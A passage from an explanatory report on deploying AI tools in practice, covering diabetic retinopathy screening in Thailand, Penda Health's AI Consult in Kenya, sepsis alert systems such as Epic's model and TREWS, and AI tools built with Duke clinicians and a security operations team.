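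Google was also working with local medical staff on other ideas, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and making the model better at reading imperfect photographs. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor with a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that makes a competing system, told MIT Technology Review that an AI should fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty instead of rejecting it. Specialist review of doubtful photographs is a step towards such a process.

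### Accuracy in the same programme

The accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed data from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. As a precaution, regional retina specialists also read every image. A separate panel of specialists decided which patients had sight-threatening disease. The study appeared two years after the field study but ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so its results do not show how the system performed after Google had learned from the fieldwork.

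| Detecting sight-threatening disease | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Precision | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system detected more serious disease than the specialists did, with almost the same false-alarm rate, but clinics could still struggle to use it. If a system detected 91% of serious disease in the photographs it accepted but rejected 21% of all photographs, it would identify only about 72% of serious disease on the day of screening, assuming disease was equally common in accepted and rejected photographs. Whether disease was found in the other patients would depend on what happened after their photographs were rejected.

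In the accuracy study, 31.5% of patients received a referral. That figure includes referrals for retinopathy, swelling in the central retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it can't show how many people had to travel because their images were ungradable.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the results, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept that the system was accurate but question how much it would help in practice. They call several of its suggested benefits "implied but unproven", including the claim that software would judge more objectively than hurried staff which photographs were ungradable. Yuan and Lee also point out that Thailand's screening programme normally uses graders who are not retina specialists, so its results might be worse than the study's. They add that finding more disease will not save patients' sight if they can't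 get treatment.

### How far the findings apply elsewhere

Much of what Beede and colleagues saw was local, including the lighting, the internet connections and the distance to a specialist. Conditions may have differed considerably even within the Thai programme. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in the accuracy study. The review doesn't explain the range, but if it compares clinics, the same software rejected almost five times the share of images in the worst clinic as in the best. In that case, no single rejection rate could predict how the system would work in a new clinic.

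Poor photographs also occur outside Thailand. *Replication study* cites an estimate that only 75% of the images in a large public collection from EyePACS, an American screening network, were gradable. Because people rather than Google's software judged those images, the 25% that were ungradable is not directly comparable with the Thai figure. It still suggests that designers should expect many unusable photographs even in better-equipped clinics.

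Programmes also differ in how they handle refusals and false alarms. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation in which eight commercial systems, run on English screening records, wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of cases with no visible retinopathy. In the arrangement tested in England, every flagged case goes to a human grader, so a mistaken flag takes up the grader's time, but the patient does not have to travel unless the grader finds something.

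### Wider use since the study

Google has continued to expand the system, which it calls ARDA. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that ARDA had screened over 200,000 patients worldwide. The company now advises developers to design AI around the people who use it and to keep monitoring a system after launch, because patients and surroundings change. In February 2025, Jackie Wang, Google's country director for Thailand, announced that Google and its partner Perceptra would support about one million free screenings in underserved Thai communities over ten years. That is roughly 100,000 a year, about 2% of the 4.5 million Thais with diabetes in the 2020 estimate.

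The Thai news site Sanook reported in November 2026 that the health ministry and the drug company Bayer were promoting AI retinal screening on a larger scale, with a target of four million people, though not necessarily with Google's system. Targets and patient counts do not show how many photographs a system rejects or whether the patients whose photographs are rejected ever see a specialist.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that AI-supported screening can improve attendance at specialist follow-up appointments. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received it were almost twice as likely to attend. If this is because they got their results immediately, patients with rejected photographs would miss this benefit, because they leave the clinic without a result.

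## An AI check on clinicians' decisions at Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool only comments on what clinicians have written and leaves every decision to them, unlike Google's screening system in Thailand. Researchers have studied how often clinicians used the tool, how they responded after a redesign, and whether their patients did better.

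### Clinical officers and what the tool reads

Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya. They are not doctors, but they can diagnose and prescribe independently. They study for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). They treat patients of all ages for almost any complaint. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialist backup.

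Penda had already tried a simpler safeguard in 2019 and 2020, when it added fixed rules to its electronic medical record to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality programmes. But the rules covered few conditions, whereas a language model can comment on any case a clinician describes in writing.

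AI Consult receives the patient's age, sex and vital signs, the clinician's notes, and any test results, diagnosis and prescriptions entered so far, but not the patient's name. In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked signs of anaemia in a blood test. Because the test results had been entered, the tool could point out the signs, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

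### The first version: advice on request

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians used it by clicking a button in the patient's record and choosing a kind of feedback, such as a short summary or a treatment plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 258,106 visits between 1 February and 1 October. Clinicians used the tool in 56,050 of them (21.7%), and the share rose from 4% to 47% over the period.

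Korom and colleagues put adoption of the first version at about 60% of visits. Their denominator may differ from that of Obong’o and colleagues, who appear to have included laboratory and dental visits, in which clinicians hardly ever used the tool.

Use varied widely between clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2024 clinicians used the tool in 81% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic but 41% at Umoja 2. The records that Obong’o and colleagues analysed identified the clinic but not the clinician, so the 47% could mean that every clinician used the tool in about half of visits, or that half of them used it in nearly every visit. A manager would need to respond differently in the second case, because many clinicians would not have adopted the tool at all.

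Obong'o and colleagues also collected data from 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers. Twenty said the tool added useful insights to their own thinking, and 13 said it led to more thorough care, for example by pointing out steps they had missed. Seven described early scepticism or fear, including a fear that the tool would replace them. Training and support from colleagues eased these worries.

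The reasons for not using the tool were mostly practical. Some clinicians saved it for complex or unclear cases, and others used it occasionally to confirm a decision. Internet failures delayed its answers. It sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or treatment that departed from national guidelines. Nine staff thought it could lengthen a consultation, while 13 said it saved them time they would have spent consulting a colleague.

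Obong’o and colleagues conclude that overconfidence will limit the use of a tool that clinicians must request, because they won't ask for help when they feel sure. The study did not compare errors in visits with and without the tool, so it doesn't show that this confidence was misplaced. Skipping the tool for a simple cold may be sensible when patients are waiting. But clinicians who don't realize they have overlooked something have no reason to click the button.

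### Reading advice without acting on it

Clinicians rated 31% of the first version's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. To study what clinicians did with the advice, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the longest form of feedback. In 62% of these visits, the clinicians changed nothing in response.

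That is reasonable if the original plan was sound, but often it wasn't. In 547 visits, the panel found a safety concern in the clinician's first notes, most often an inappropriate drug. After using the tool, clinicians removed or reduced the risk in 118 of those visits (22%). In 362 visits, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool.

The tool's advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those (58%) the clinician followed at least part of it. Agweyu and colleagues say clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no evidence that the harmful advice hurt patients.

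That comparison probably makes clinicians look worse at judging advice than they were. When the researchers reviewed the cases with major safety concerns, they found that in most of them the tool had endorsed a mistake already in the notes or otherwise failed to correct one. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following a useful correction means changing the plan and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. The difference between the 58% and the 22% therefore partly reflects how much easier it is to leave a plan unchanged.

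Together, the two studies suggest that the first version helped in roughly 10% of the visits that contained a risk, if clinicians used it in 47% of visits and each use removed or reduced an existing risk 22% of the time. This estimate assumes that the visits with the longest feedback were typical, but clinicians may have chosen to use the tool for harder cases.

### The second version: checks in the background

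In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. When a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the record to the model. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the plan unchanged.

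NPR reports a case that the button would probably have missed. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until a yellow alert about his raised heart rate prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says the tool's advice is helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

The timing of the checks mattered a great deal. Penda first ran them when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. Facebook's developers had similarly ignored Infer's reports until they arrived during code review.

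Penda also had to reduce false alarms. Early versions gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history, and flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, even though Penda doesn't routinely take children's blood pressure. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check on notes the clinician was still writing, which could produce one pop-up after another. Penda fixed this fault and relaxed the standard for a complete history.

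The tool also had to be fast. It slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and Penda's engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Slower reasoning models handle difficult medical questions better, but Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because late advice would be of little use.

### Persuading clinicians to respond

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so Penda could count the alerts these clinicians would have seen.

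Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. OpenAI says many clinicians ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. Some alerts also didn't appear reliably in the early weeks.

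In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment, which had three parts:

- **Coaching.** Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool and discussed real cases in which it had improved care. They also taught clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been doing so after the patient had already collected the medicine.
- **Measurement.** Penda tracked how each clinician responded to alerts, and told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their colleagues. Many were surprised by the result.
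- **Incentives.** Penda gave recognition to clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

| Share of visits | Alerts shown, at the start | Alerts shown, at the end | Alerts hidden, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first check was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |
| A final check was red | 35–40% | 20% | 40% |

The fall in the first row suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

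Coaching and incentives may not explain all of the improvement. Penda made the tool faster and more reliable shortly before the campaign, and clinicians were gaining experience with it throughout. To separate these causes, Penda would have needed a third group with the improved tool but no coaching.

Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate also gave them a reason to clear red alerts even if they only rewrote the notes and didn't change the treatment. The rate is somewhat related to quality of care. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended in green. But the physicians, like the AI, judged each visit from the notes, so rewritten notes could have affected their ratings too.

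### Fewer errors in 2025

The study covered about 39,600 visits. Its headline figure of 39,849 seems to result from two swapped digits in the size of one group. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the weeks from 1 March, during active deployment.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Approximate error rate without and with the tool |
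|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 57% and 49% |

Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error about every 18 visits and one treatment error about every 14. The rates in the last column follow from those figures. By the panel's standards, about half of the visits with the tool still contained a treatment error. History-taking errors fell by 32% and errors in ordering tests by 10%.

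In February, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Korom and colleagues take the larger effect afterwards as evidence for active deployment. The left-in-red rates support this, but the error ratings alone don't establish that the tool's effect grew, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

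Some of the improvement may also come from better notes rather than better care. At the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 without it. If a clinician asked about a patient's allergies but didn't write down the answer, the panel would see a gap in the history. Better notes can't easily explain all of the improvement, though, because clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong drugs. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

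Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

The software raised alerts about two patients who later died. One was a young adult with chest pain in the group with hidden alerts, and the software had flagged that the patient needed a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with low oxygen in the group with visible alerts, and the software had recommended giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw that recommendation, because it came during the early weeks, when alerts did not always appear.

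OpenAI had an interest in the result because it supplies the model behind AI Consult. It funded the study, helped with the analysis and reporting, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and advised Penda on the tool's development. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and ten worked for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could bias the main comparison, but an independent trial is still needed. In March 2026, Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warned against "premature celebration" of the error reductions.

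### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in Nature Medicine in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

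The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who saw alerts for one patient would remember them when treating the next. The 2025 study suggests this was a risk, since clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some red alerts. If the trial had randomised patients, those in the comparison group would have benefited from this learning, and the tool would have looked less effective than it was.

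The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

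The raw percentages slightly favour ordinary care, but the adjusted result favours the tool. This can happen when the two groups are unevenly spread across clinics, as they were in this trial. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. In the invented example below, the tool reduces failures by a quarter in both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group attended the clinic with sicker patients.

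| Treatment failures (invented figures) | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 48 of 1,600 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 16 of 1,600 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 51 of 2,000 (2.6%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but readers could easily miss that the decrease exists only after adjustment. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

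The process of care improved more clearly. In 2,000 visits that the expert panel reviewed, clinicians with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) and a comprehensive note (1.68). But the software made it easy to copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been grading text the AI wrote. More specific checks found no improvement in antibiotic use, malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

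### Why the trial found no clear benefit for patients

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic given the results of the 2025 study. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, preventing 13% of those errors would reduce failures from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17, not 10. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors, but it would have to be far larger to halve the failure rate.

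If the tool really reduces the odds of failure by 23%, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that effect, under the original assumptions about power and clustering. Hospital admissions and deaths are much rarer, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in them. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

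Follow-up lasted only 14 days, so the trial could not detect benefits that take months or years to appear, such as fewer strokes because clinicians found high blood pressure early. But clinicians with the tool did not diagnose high blood pressure more often (4.7% of the relevant patients, compared with 5.5% without it), so longer follow-up would be unlikely to show a benefit of that kind. It might show others, such as fewer repeated errors for the same patient.

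Good usual care at Penda may have limited how much the tool could improve patients' outcomes. The company regularly audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, and most Kenyan clinics have fewer resources. Only 2% of patients had treatment failures, so there was little room to reduce them. There was much more room to reduce treatment errors, which the 2025 panel found in more than half of visits without the tool in the same network, only weeks before the trial.

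This gap between errors and failures supports another explanation, that better decisions often don't change how a patient feels two weeks later. Co-author Alastair Denniston says in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better with little treatment. A patient with a viral infection, for example, will usually recover with or without an antibiotic. Preventing the unnecessary prescription still saves money and helps slow antibiotic resistance, but it doesn't prevent a treatment failure.

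Better prescribing could make some patients less satisfied. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients go elsewhere when they don't get the medicine they expect. If so, a tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions may look worse on any outcome based on whether patients seek more care.

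Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. Counting partial adherence as success would therefore hide many unjustified responses.

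The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it tested the tool under fairly ordinary conditions. A network that coached its clinicians as intensively as Penda did in March 2025 might see a larger effect. Some benefit may have spread to the comparison group, because colleagues in the same clinic talk to each other. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, and any clinicians in the comparison group who had used the tool before may have kept some of what they had learned.

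The most convincing explanations seem to be the trial's low power and the mildness of most illnesses, which reinforce each other. Mateen calls the results "reassuring but also sobering". The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit within two weeks is unlikely. The trial also cannot rule out rare harms, although the researchers did not attribute any hospital admission or death to the tool.

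### Whether adoption counts as success

The 47% use that Obong’o and colleagues reasonably treated as an achievement was a poor measure of safety, because clinicians often read good advice and continued with a risky plan. Use became almost meaningless as a measure after the redesign, when the software checked every visit automatically. It was close to 100% from the first day, but clinicians who could see the red alerts left as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't.

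Penda's left-in-red rate was more informative because it tracked what happened after an alert. Managers could also use it to coach the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved. But it depended on how the AI rated the notes. If the model missed a serious illness, the visit would end in green and count as a success.

A clinic could reasonably keep AI Consult without proof that it reduces treatment failures. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, not including installation, support or coaching, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient. At the trial's central estimate of five failures prevented per 1,000 patients, running the model costs about $8 for each failure prevented. The tool may prevent none, in which case the clinic would be paying for better notes and perhaps better decisions, and should not tell patients that the tool makes recovery more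 likely.

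## Involving users in the design of safety measures

Clinicians at Penda Health did little about the AI's red alerts until managers coached them. A common piece of advice is to involve users earlier, while designers can still change the measure. This can mean consulting users, where designers ask for opinions and then decide alone. It can mean designing the measure together, where users and designers share the work and the choices about what to build. It can also mean users having the power to set or refuse a rule. A questionnaire about a hospital alert only consults the nurses who fill it in, whereas a nurse who can switch the alert off has power over it, even if nobody asked for her opinion.

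### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which inflammation throughout the body damages the organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. Many hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff.

In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic medical records supplier, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

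*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research in which the Epic model, at its usual alert settings, had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% in admitted patients. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of hospital patients, which is consistent with those figures. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model detects about 23 of them, misses 47, and raises false alarms for about 170 other patients.

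In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic made no calculation error but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some correct alerts probably gave staff no new information.

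The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient a few weeks earlier. The nurses' complaints influenced the safeguard only after it was in use, and their immediate effect was to stop the alerts rather than improve them.

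Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new one had a precision of 13–26% and the old one 7–14%. Epic had changed the type of model and let hospitals tune it to their own patients. A developer can make these technical improvements without designing the alerts with clinicians.

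The new version still produces many false alarms. Its recall and precision at the University of Michigan imply that it would flag about 19% of visits there. That is roughly the share the old model was criticised for flagging, though the new version would catch more sepsis cases. Across the four systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

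The 60% recall also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the model misses all of them, it catches about 42% of all cases there.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

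### TREWS and the timing of alerts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who used it at a 285-bed hospital. The hospital's previous alert was based on fixed rules. One doctor called it "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to reorder the same blood test, even for patients they had already judged not to have sepsis.

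Before introducing TREWS, the team explained it to clinicians, discussed how it would fit into their work, and recruited respected colleagues to support it. The team ran it only in the emergency department for the first four months while refining it. Clinicians could ask questions about the design and have the interface and alert sensitivity adjusted for their department. When an alert appeared, they could confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they knew more.

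Feedback from clinicians also changed the timing of the alerts. Designers of sepsis models usually try to predict the illness as early as possible, but clinicians wanted to check an alert against signs they could observe in the patient. The team therefore made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This change gave up some warning time to make the alerts easier to believe, and a designer who judged the system by how early it predicted sepsis would have seen it as a loss.

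Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues say that users of most such systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. An evaluation shows that a clinician responded to the alert, but not that the patient's treatment changed.

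| | Epic, first version | Epic, second version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 82% |
| Precision | 12% | 13–26% | 38% |
| Share of patients or visits with an alert | Nearly 20% | About 5–19% | About 7% |

The bottom row includes estimates calculated from the other published figures, and the TREWS estimate assumes one alert per visit. The precision figures are not strictly comparable because, for Epic's models, researchers applied their own definition of sepsis to patients' records. For TREWS, the 38% is the share of evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed, and the alert may have influenced their judgment.

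The clinicians based their trust in the model on their experience with it, their colleagues' opinions and published tests. They did not need to understand how it worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked fixed thresholds, as the old alert had. But Henry and colleagues interviewed only people who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, so they may have missed clinicians who disliked it.

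### How much of the difference is due to involvement?

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, compares Epic's model with TREWS and concludes that designing TREWS with clinicians appears to be a major reason it did better. Mirugwe acknowledges that the systems also differed in their training data, their definition of what to predict, the hospitals that used them, and the support those hospitals gave.

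Accuracy alone could explain much of the gap. Even if clinicians had acted on every alert from Epic's first version, they would have caught only 33% of sepsis cases. If they had responded to 45% of TREWS alerts, the top of the usual range, they would have caught about 37% (0.82 × 0.45). At the actual response rate of 89%, the estimate is about 73%. These estimates assume that clinicians respond equally often to correct and false alerts, but they suggest that a good model with a mediocre response rate can catch more cases than a model that misses two-thirds of them, even with clinicians' full cooperation.

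The two causes are also hard to separate, because people are more likely to respond to accurate alerts. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The figure is second-hand, but if it is right, the many false alarms may be enough to explain it, regardless of who designed the system.

It is also unclear how early clinicians began to shape TREWS. Mirugwe says the developers treated joint design as a requirement from the outset, but cites a paper about a different system, at Duke University. Henry and colleagues describe something closer to consultation, in which clinicians influenced the timing, settings and interface of a model the developers had already built from five years of hospital records.

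Some evidence suggests that TREWS helped patients. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* links TREWS to antibiotic treatment 1.85 hours sooner. But TREWS was running for both groups in the comparison of death rates. Wards that answer alerts late may be overstretched and give worse care in other ways, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers recorded. The comparison therefore can't show whether TREWS reduced deaths, let alone whether clinicians' involvement in its design did.

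*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). The studies covered many kinds of alert system, so a lower death rate after a hospital introduces TREWS would not by itself show that working with clinicians had helped.

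### Sponsors and end users at Duke

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI on the Front Lines* describes 15 AI tools developed over five years at Duke Health, an American hospital group. The article argues that staff often resist a tool because the managers who sponsor it get most of the benefit, while the staff get extra work and less control over their decisions.

The leaders of one intensive care unit wanted fewer patients sent there unnecessarily, so they asked for a tool to help emergency doctors identify heart attack patients who could safely go elsewhere. Heart specialists, data scientists and others spent a year designing it, without the emergency doctors who would have to use it. The launch failed within three weeks. One emergency doctor said, "We don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job". The doctors also had to enter data into a separate system, and managers could see whenever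 a doctor departed from the tool's advice.

Before building a tool for blood clots in the lungs, a later team asked emergency doctors what they needed. Heart specialists wanted low-risk patients treated outside the hospital, whereas the emergency doctors' main problem was arranging follow-up appointments. The team worked to make those appointments easier to get. It also persuaded hospital leaders to change emergency doctors' performance measures so that identifying low-risk patients counted in their favour.

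Emergency clinicians at Duke wanted to keep making the final diagnosis and ordering tests and drugs. The developers of the hospital's new sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, left those tasks to them and had the tool help with work they valued less. The developers also invited the people behind the hospital's existing sepsis alert to help design a test comparing the alert with Sepsis Watch. Clinicians therefore had some power over what the tool did, as well as a chance to comment. But the article gives no response rates or patient outcomes for the tool, so it offers little evidence about whether involving clinicians in this way made patients safer.

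Involvement also takes users' time. Developers may need staff to reconcile inconsistent records, check predictions and explain how staff make decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends involving users from the first day but giving as much of this work as possible to the people who stand to benefit. For a kidney disease tool at Duke, kidney specialists checked the data so that the family doctors who would receive the alerts didn't have to. Duke then created a post for a clinician who screened the alerts for over 50,000 patients and passed on only the convincing ones.

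The researchers focused on tools that Duke had introduced successfully. If the teams behind failed tools consulted users just as often, this focus would make consultation seem more effective than it is. The kidney tool may also have succeeded more because of the extra member of staff than because of the family doctors' comments on its design.

### Tools built with a security team

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer partnership, in which two doctoral students spent six months with a multinational company's security operations centre, the team that investigates possible attacks on the company's computers. The students attended meetings, did some of the analysts' work, and built AI tools that they demonstrated every week or two. The study had 18 participants, including the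 company's head of information security.

The students built three tools on a shared platform:

- **The query builder** turned an analyst's request into a search of the company's security logs. Each search system has its own query language, and the correct query can be hard to write.
- **The root cause tool** read the records of an incident and drafted a report on what had happened and why. To discourage guessing, its instructions required the model to write that information was unavailable when the records didn't contain it.
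- **The asset discovery tool** looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security system and drafted emails to their owners.

At first, the query builder wrote poor queries for the company's own systems and sometimes invented values, because its examples came almost entirely from the security vendor's website. The vendor's AI query builder had a similar weakness. The students added a separate box for pasting in logs and asked analysts for examples from their daily work. The analysts were busy and contributed few until the centre's director told them to. After these changes, the analysts reported using the tool more often and finding it much less disruptive.

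The asset discovery tool was less successful. It needed automatic access to internal systems, which the company's AI governance team had not approved. Further discussions did not lead to approval, so analysts had to supply the data by hand. The students and analysts could decide together what the tool should do, but neither group could approve the access it needed.

Analysts continued to use the tools to some extent after the students left. One recently hired analyst reported using the root cause tool regularly and starting investigations with it. Another said, "I don't use this tool everyday, but when I need it, I use it." Hahn and colleagues call this sustained adoption, but they do not report how many analysts used each tool or how often. These few comments could reflect regular use by most of the team or by only two or three people.

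The study also had no comparison group. Analysts were not allowed to put security alerts into ChatGPT, but the new tools ran inside the company. The analysts might have welcomed any competent AI tool approved for confidential data, even one they had no part in designing. The students evaluated their own work by talking to people they had worked with for months, who may have been reluctant to criticise it.

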